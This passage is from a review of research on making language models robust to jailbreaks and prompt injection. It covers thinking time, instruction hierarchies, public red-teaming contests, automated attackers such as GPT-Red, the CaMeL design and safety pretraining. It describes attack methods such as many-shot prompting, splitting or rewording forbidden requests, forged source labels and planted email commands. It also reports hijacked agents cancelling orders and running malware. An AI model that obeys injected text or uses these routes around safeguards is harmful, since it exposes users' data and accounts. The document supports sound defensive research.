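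Many of the tasks were artificial, so that nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. In one set, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had written. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The researchers varied the attacker's budget as well as the model's thinking time, using several kinds of attack:

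- A many-shot attack fills the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Its budget is the length of the text.
- An automated red-teamer makes up to 25 attempts and learns from each failure.
- A soft-token attack uses white-box access to insert arbitrary lists of numbers where the model expects words.
- A web page contains planted commands, repeated more often as the budget grows.

For a given attack budget, the attacker's success rate usually fell toward zero as thinking time increased. In a few cases it rose first. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct number, the model failed to do so with very little thinking time, did so with a little more, and ignored the attacker with plenty. Unrestricted soft tokens soon brought the success rate close to 100%, but customers of commercial services can't use them. When the researchers limited the size of the numbers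 in the soft tokens, longer thinking helped the defender on nearly every task.

A developer pays for adversarial training once but pays for thinking time on every request, including harmless ones. However, longer thinking also improves ordinary answers, and the developer doesn't need to guess the attack in advance.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 published jailbreaks and averaged the model's scores over the worst tenth of its replies to each request. This average improved almost steadily with thinking time. But when the automated red-teamer could write its own attacks, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking time, often by removing the harmful purpose and asking for general information that would still serve that purpose.

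Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading rather than to a failure of robustness, because an informative answer to the reworded question may not break any of OpenAI's rules. That is a fair defence of the model, but the attacker still gets useful information, much like the testers who got it from Fable 5.1 by splitting up forbidden tasks.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of thinking time, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

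| Level of thinking | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest thinking level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. That's a real gain, but still far from the near-zero rates on arithmetic. The bottom row probably overstates the benefit, because the lowest level was tested on attacks that had already worked against a model that thought for longer, while the highest was tested on attacks that had only worked against models that thought for less time.

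Zaremba and colleagues explain the gap between artificial and realistic tasks by comparing the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to a strange case, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law. The model also has to know the rules and distinguish instructions from data in its input. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules and thinking time helps it apply them, but neither fills gaps in the rules.

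An attacker can also try to stop the model from reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that did this and combined it with a many-shot attack. The combination worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. This attack is easier to detect than most because a company can watch for unusually short reasoning, whereas in most of the other attacks the models reasoned for about as long as usual.

### Visible reasoning and tools

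OpenAI hides its models' chains of thought from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a developer leaves them visible. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of each model's reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model stopped reasoning early, they prompted it to continue, and at the token limit they made it answer.

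The table shows the approximate share of cases in which a model behaved correctly. The first three rows are based only on the final answer, and the last only on the reasoning.

| Test | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Keeping a secret in its instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Refusing harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
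| Ignoring planted instructions, in the reasoning | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

The first three rows agree well with the OpenAI study. Thinking helped when the prompt stated exactly what to ignore or protect, but did almost nothing to help with harmful requests, where the model had to judge for itself. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead, longer thinking made every result worse. R1-Qwen-14B's score for keeping secrets fell by about 60%, and refusal of harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

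Longer outputs are more likely to leak forbidden content because each token is another chance to reveal it. If each token has a 0.01% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Real tokens aren't equally risky, but writing more can't lower the total risk, because later tokens can't remove what the attacker has already read.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final result, so there may be no harm if the model considers the instruction but doesn't follow it. Someone who wants a password or a dangerous recipe can read it in the reasoning. The open-weight models that FAR.AI attacked by supplying the start of their output often revealed harmful information in their reasoning.

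Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated tools that a model could call partway through its thinking, and planted instructions to misuse them. Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens for reasoning, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. This was a rough test, since the models had no real tools and the researchers made little effort to optimise their attacks. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a Gray Swan competition, people extracted it from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

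Extra thinking time may also help less robust models least. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it gave more protection to models that were already robust, and that differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning can apply a safety instruction to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble something in the training data. Even light fine-tuning on attacked data should then make additional thinking more effective. If so, thinking time can't replace adversarial training, but the two should work well together.

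### Safety lost in reasoning training

Deliberative alignment teaches reasoning first and safety afterwards. Many open reasoning models were made in the opposite order, by training an existing chat model on long worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects refusals.

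The clearest case is OpenThinker-7B, which was built on a Qwen2.5 chat model that already had safety training. OpenThinker-7B gave harmful answers to 43% of the plainly harmful requests in JailbreakBench, even without an adversarial attack. Qwen2.5 chat models with at least 3 billion parameters had refused more than 90% of a different set of harmful requests in FAR.AI's refusal test, also without an attack.

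Li and colleagues tested whether reasoning training had erased the refusals or only suppressed them. They first changed the prompts of two reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from Llama and Qwen models. Adding examples of refusal to the prompt cut the Llama-based model's harmful answers from 33% to 17% on JailbreakBench and from 29% to 1% on AdvBench. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 77%. Some ability to refuse had therefore survived, but using it seemed to impair reasoning.

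They then removed the parts of each network that mattered most for reasoning. To find them, they scored each part by

S = |W| · ‖X‖

where W is the strength of a connection and X is the signal reaching it. They took the top 40% on reasoning problems, left out any that were also in the top 30% on safety data, and deleted the rest. Both models became much safer. Deleting a random 20% of the network made no difference.

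A model that has lost the ability to reason might look safe only because its answers are too poor to be harmful. The researchers' repair method, SafeReAct, helps to rule this out. It trains the complete model to match, on harmful requests, the internal activity of the cut-down version when that version is also reminded not to write harmful content. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's activity on reasoning problems unchanged. The table gives the share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, followed by accuracy on GSM8K.

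| Model | Before | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 33%, 88% | 2%, 85% | 27%, 63% | 0%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B | 45%, 92% | 47%, 92% | 8%, 71% | 1%, 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43%, 93% | 41%, 85% | 9%, 79% | 0%, 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 14B | 23%, 94% | 17%, 86% | 7%, 81% | 0%, 94% |

SafeReAct nearly eliminated the harmful answers and lowered mathematics accuracy by at most 2 points. It uses no examples of safe replies, so most of the safe behaviour must already have been in the network and was more likely suppressed than erased. SafeChain, which fine-tunes on 50,000 safe replies written in a reasoning style, made most of the models safer but worse at mathematics. Circuit breakers worked on only one of the four models, another sign that a defence developed on ordinary chat models may not transfer to reasoning models.

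Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek didn't build its models from safety-trained versions. The models are therefore weaker evidence that reasoning training causes the loss. But other kinds of specialised training seem to have a similar effect. A Llama model trained on medicine gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests before the repair and 6% after, and a finance model's rate fell from 47% to 3%.

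Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 4% or lower after the repair. However, the researchers had used JailbreakBench to decide how much of the network to cut, which favours their method on that test. They also didn't run adaptive attacks, so jailbreaks may still get past the refusals that the repair restored for plain requests. Developers would be safest running new safety tests after any substantial training that follows safety fine-tuning.

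### From rules to reasons

Late in 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October, argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

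Teaching a model the reasons for safety rules extends the original case for deliberative alignment. A written rule covers more situations than a set of examples, and the reason for the rule covers still more. Attackers look for requests that no rule quite fits, and a model that understood a rule's purpose could refuse a harmless-sounding version of a dangerous question. The model could also be easier to persuade, since an attacker can easily invent a good purpose for a dangerous request.

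OpenAI has kept fixed limits as well. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the absolute prohibitions are the same and the order of authority is essentially unchanged. In his view, the Model Spec is still a set of principles for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character.

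Some of the additions directly address attacks. The Spec now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, and models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That should make it harder to excuse a harmful action by calling it a test. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, which an attacker would choose.

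Reasoning models still have difficulty following several kinds of rules at once. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested models on written rules about both safety and behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 followed both kinds more often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that doesn't reason at length. But even the strongest models of the time could still improve at satisfying both together.

No robustness score can yet measure the new Spec's effect. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models don't fully reflect the new Spec. The closest figure is GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, but Astra also had adversarial training, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning about the rules.

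## Agents that read hostile text: prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker controls only material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. Rules about which requests to refuse are little help, because the user's request is harmless. The harm is usually an action, such as sending private data to a stranger or changing a line of code, so these attacks matter most for agents, which can act on what they read.

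### Telling data from commands

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from Anna, a colleague, and the email ends by asking the reader to book the small meeting room for Tuesday. The assistant should mention the request in the summary but not book the room. If the user had asked it to deal with Anna's email, booking the room would have been right. Anna's sentence is identical in both cases, so the assistant has to use what the user wanted, not the sentence's wording, to decide whether to treat it as information or a command.

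Training a model to refuse certain topics doesn't help, because most of the actions attackers want are ordinary ones, such as booking a room. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks for any urgent emails. A fake marketing email then gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, both of which are routine actions for an email assistant.

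A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part starts and who sent it, but the network processes all the parts in the same way. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this uniformity the structural cause of prompt injection. Databases once had a similar weakness that let attackers type commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it by making databases treat form input strictly as data. Language models have no separate channel for data, so developers have tried to train them to distinguish it from instructions.

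### Training an order of authority

OpenAI made the first attempt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared existing models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. They proposed ranking the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns, such as a web page. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it doesn't. It should refuse only if it cannot proceed otherwise.

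They generated two kinds of training example. For instructions that fit, they took a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and spread its parts across the levels. The model then learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For instructions that don't fit, they took a good answer and added an attack to the input afterwards. If s is the developer's instructions, u the user's request, d the web page and a the attack, then

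target: y is a good answer to (s, u, d)

training: choose θ to maximise log P_θ(y | s, u, d with a inserted)

The model learns to behave as though the attack weren't there. For web pages, the attacks came from a second model trained with reinforcement learning to confuse the target.

Wallace and colleagues made a drastic simplification: they assumed the model should ignore every instruction it encounters while browsing or using a tool. This works when a user wants Anna's email summarised, but not when the user wants the model to act on Anna's requests.

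The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained the same way but without these examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections through tools other than a browser. The model generalised much better than FAR.AI's classifiers did when an attack moved to the front of the text. Describing the ranking in the model's instructions, without the training, worked far less well.

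The trained model refused more often on two sets of harmless prompts, one of which imitated jailbreaks. The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

In *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe three difficulties with this training. A model may break a rule because it failed to follow a difficult instruction, not because it obeyed the wrong person. Many conflicts are subtle, and a model can score well by refusing too much. They trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning on tasks meant to avoid these problems, generating new attacks during training. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

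The trained model also got a perfect score on an internal test of prompt injections against agents, but the test used only fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues had already shown with GPT-5 Mini that a model can withstand a fixed attack every time and still often fail against an adaptive one, so the perfect score is weak evidence of robustness.

Training of this kind also makes the model depend on the surrounding software to label each piece of text with its true source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge these labels, so that a tool's output appears to come from someone more trusted. A model that has learned to respect the labels will give the forged text more weight, so an attacker gains more from a false label when the training works well.

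### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute let the public attack agents running on 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 simulated scenarios, such as one where an assistant had access to medical records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour tested.

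Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talked to the agent as its user. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so the groups aren't perfectly matched, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. A single try produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

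Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the others as well. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in a separate test of web agents. On average, another model was also hijacked in 82.5% of the tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, but in only 39.1% of those where one hijacked DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who can break the most robust model therefore has a good chance against weaker ones without practising on them.

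Scale explained little of the variation in robustness. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable overall, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed greatly in robustness despite similar ability. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Longer thinking had helped o1 more in tests by Zaremba and colleagues. However, the attacker in those tests only repeated its planted commands, while people in the contest could try something different.

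Dziemian and colleagues ran a second contest, restricted to indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually also had to leave no sign of trouble in the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models in the contest. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

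Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker seldom can. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. OpenAI's results suggest that this bound was too low. On OpenAI's copy of the contest, people succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while an automated attacker succeeded in 84%.

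### Training against a stronger attacker

OpenAI trained that attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play together with a group of defending models, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing the user's task, which discouraged them from resisting by doing less. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

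GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, it got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's newer models have also improved. The next table gives attack success rates for an earlier and a later model from each company.

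| Test | Attacker's budget | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over single attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, run with OpenAI | 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, reported by Anthropic | 15 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.5% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% |
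| Coding agents, adaptive attacker | 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8, 2.09% | Claude Fable 5, 0.41% |

The Astra figures come from OpenAI, which tested the model on Gray Swan's attacks with safeguards on. The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the Fable 5 figure from Digital Applied (2026), both reporting on Anthropic's system cards. The two companies may not have used the same selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so the second and third rows don't show which company is ahead. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1, released in September, is its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark.

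The first two rows show very different success rates for attacks on Astra. In OpenAI's own test, about one attempt in 480 succeeds on average, but an attacker with 15 of Gray Swan's proven attacks succeeds in about one scenario in twelve. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to run the internal test, so the outside test is probably a better measure of how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

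Much of the progress in protecting browser agents from prompt injection has come from safeguards around the model. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning switched off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. These results are very good, but the 31.5% rate is the relevant one for judging whether fine-tuning alone makes a model robust, because it was measured without safeguards.

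Safeguards had helped much less a few months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through the screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, 30 would almost certainly have been enough, so some cases evidently resisted all 200. The same model's coding agent withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. Robustness in one kind of agent may therefore not carry over to another built on the same model.

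The more capable models in a family also do not reliably resist prompt injection better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates on OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection test of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On OpenAI's medical benchmarks for professionals, Sol ranks first, Terra second and Luna third. In the next generation, the stronger model, Astra, was more robust. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, more than ten times Astra's.

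### A vendor's benchmark

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers models from many more developers. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises the benchmark partly on how often the attacks succeed. *FrontierBreach* uses long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with planted attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. With five attempts per case, the success rate was 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error for Astra and Fable are about 4 points, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the two is more robust.

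PromptArmor chose the cases, and a different choice would have raised or lowered all these rates, so comparisons between related models are more informative. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 33.3% of cases, which supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed in 31.4%, but its further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, failed in 50.0%, a difference well outside the margins of error. The added training made Kimi more capable without protecting it from injection, and may have made the model easier to hijack, much as reasoning training can suppress refusals.

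Results since 2025 count against the idea that scale and ordinary fine-tuning are enough to make agents robust to prompt injection, but they give fairly good support to heavy adversarial training. There is a separate dispute over whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

### Can training drive the rate low enough?

The case for optimism is that attacks are succeeding less often. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The company found no loss of general ability and expects stronger attackers to keep producing more robust models. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a broader claim about Opus 5 by Boris Cherny of Anthropic. He said the attack success rate falls to about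 zero when a well-aligned model is combined with detectors for injected text and with auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code that screens its actions.

A low success rate can still be too high if attackers can repeat the attack for free. An attacker who sends one email to 10,000 assistants, each with a 0.21% chance of following the injected instructions, can expect about 21 successes. When discussing its browser agent, Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

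OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about solutions inside the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. Neither statement is a proof, and both came before the best results of 2026. But those results only measure how often particular attackers succeeded, and a rate of zero in 129 scenarios can't show that a better attacker would also fail.

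### Separating commands from data by design

The alternative is to build the system so that a hijacked model can't do much harm. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, divides the work:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan needs, such as a date.
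3. Ordinary software runs the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of Anna's email and wants any meeting in it added to the calendar. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox. The first model never reads the instruction, and the second has no way to carry it out. Because the plan contains no forwarding step, nothing gets forwarded, however badly the second model behaves. A success rate cannot provide that guarantee.

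The attacker can still supply a false date or distort the summary. If the user asks the assistant to deal with Anna's email, nobody can write the full plan in advance, because the right actions depend on what the email says. The system must then either ask the user to approve each step or let the email influence the plan and give up part of the guarantee.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the model as a black box, so it works with closed commercial models. CaMeL also adds protection to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which programs and connections an agent can use. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can put secrets in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. However, CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and some of the remaining features make the plans hard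 to analyse before they run. This prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow.

Simpler limits are already in use. Blockchain News describes a check in ChatGPT that detects when the model is about to send sensitive conversation data to a third party. The check shows the user the data that would be sent and either gets confirmation or blocks the transfer.

OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't fall. Unlike the check in ChatGPT, this policy is just text that the model has to follow.

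An agent without firm limits can be made to run malware. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, that worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, explains that the agent downloaded an archive and unknowingly ran a malicious file from it. The screening classifier let the malware start and, in a few cases, then blocked the agent's own attempt to stop it.

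Willison later acknowledged that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. Training a model to ignore planted commands wouldn't have addressed it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents that might be attacked are safe only in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys they can reach.

Such limits make an agent less useful. An assistant that can't reach the inbox or the company's code is safe from most injections but can't do most of the work. When other people's text has to guide the agent's actions, protection still depends largely on how well the model judges which instructions its user would want it to follow.

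## Moving safety work into pretraining

Fine-tuning teaches chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and agents to ignore commands from strangers, so more fine-tuning can undo both behaviors. In 2023, Qi and other researchers found that it can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. A company that adapts a model to its own work may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, and anyone who has the weights can do so on purpose.

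Fine-tuning a model on another task can still weaken its safety training. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on another task, then tested it with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Its average attack score was 53.84, where lower is safer. When they repeated the fine-tuning with half of the parameters frozen, chosen for their relevance to safety, the score was 18.43, so changes to those parameters probably caused much of the loss of safety.

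Their own method first rewrites the model's weights in new coordinates that concentrate the information behind refusals in fewer numbers. Freezing just 10% of the weights then gave a score of 14.67. The method helps a customer who wants to keep the refusals, but an attacker would leave it out.

### Why safety training comes off

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Jain and others argued in 2023 that it usually adds only a thin "wrapper", which later training can remove with little data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, build on that argument. It helps to split the chance of harmful help in two:

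P(harmful help) = P(model tries to help) × P(its answer is competent, if it tries)

Refusal training lowers the first factor, often just by changing how a reply begins, and barely changes the second. Suppose a model tries to help with harmful requests 90% of the time and answers competently in 80% of those cases. It then gives harmful help 72% of the time. Refusal training that cuts the 90% to 1% lowers the total to 0.8%, but an attacker who restores the 90% brings the total back to 72% without teaching the model any chemistry. If the second factor were close to zero, the attacker would have to teach the model the subject, which takes much more data.

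Pretraining strongly influences the first factor and determines the second, so several groups have tried to build safety in at that stage. A developer who needs safety work during pretraining is no longer relying on ordinary pretraining followed by safety fine-tuning.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to lower the first factor. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, after changing the data in four ways:

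1. Two classifiers gave each document a risk score from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted.
2. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive. One web page of postcards showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. The worst documents, scoring 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles that teach the moral point.
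4. A special tag went into unsafe text at random positions, amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with harmful material.

The tag makes it possible to steer the finished model. In ordinary beam search, a program extends several candidate replies at once and keeps the most probable ones. The researchers' version, SafeBeam, adds a check at each step:

first, discard the half of the candidates with the highest P(tag comes next | text so far)

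then, from the rest, keep the k candidates with the highest P(text so far)

The user never sees the tag. It works as a built-in estimate of whether a reply is heading somewhere harmful.

All the models then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, and nearly all harmful answers disappeared. Finally, they were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step.

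| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Tags and SafeBeam also added | 8.4% |

Removing all the risky text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The average score on nine general benchmarks was 42.8% with ordinary data and 42.9% with the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education. The safety-pretrained model didn't refuse more often on 300 harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects.

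Adding the tags early also seems to matter. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of the harmful requests after the mathematics training.

Maini and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but the requests came from public test sets, and nobody rewrote them to get past a refusal. The experiment measures how well safety survives accidental damage. It provides little evidence about resistance to a determined attacker, who could in any case switch SafeBeam off if the weights were public.

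### A lower start or a slower loss?

Maini and colleagues conclude that safety-pretrained models are much more robust to later fine-tuning, with only a marginal increase in harmful answers. A critic has published an objection, arguing that these models were already safer before any safety fine-tuning, and that the mathematics training mostly returned each model to near its own level of safety before that fine-tuning.

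| Pretraining | Before safety tuning | After safety tuning | After mathematics tuning | Last rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% | 88% |
| Safety | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% | 80% |
| Safety, with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 72% |

The critic's arithmetic holds up. Maini and colleagues report rates of 44% without SafeBeam and 11% with it before safety tuning, near zero after tuning, and 38.8% and 8.3% after the mathematics training that followed. The critic read the remaining values from a chart. If mathematics training had restored 88% of the original rate in every case, the model with SafeBeam would have ended at 10.2%, not far from its actual 8.3%. By that calculation, the lower starting rate accounts for 28.6 of the 30.5 points gained. If we credit greater durability first, the lower starting rate still accounts for 23.3 points.

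The last column is only a rough guide, though, because models had to continue a harmful text in the first test and answer a request in the later ones. The critic is also right about the wording. A rise from 0.7% to 23.0% isn't marginal, and the standard model's rate grew about 24-fold, whereas Maini and colleagues say it nearly quadrupled.

The lower starting point is still useful. If later training tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained behaviour, a developer should want that behaviour to be as safe as possible. For a customer who fine-tunes the model and keeps SafeBeam on, 8.3% is far better than 38.8%. But the safety fine-tuning was almost as easy to remove as before, so the experiment is better evidence that safer pretraining improves the behaviour a model falls back to than that it makes safety fine-tuning harder to remove.

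### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the same researchers then examined how early these changes should begin (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting each model on safe text only. They added the rewritten documents, refusals and tags from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

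| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Attack suffixes found with GCG | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The main conclusion, that starting earlier is generally better, fits the SafeBeam results well on the first three tests. But with ordinary sampling, a model did best if it first trained on safe text for a while. Starting late was still better than never starting. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result that removing risky text isn't enough.

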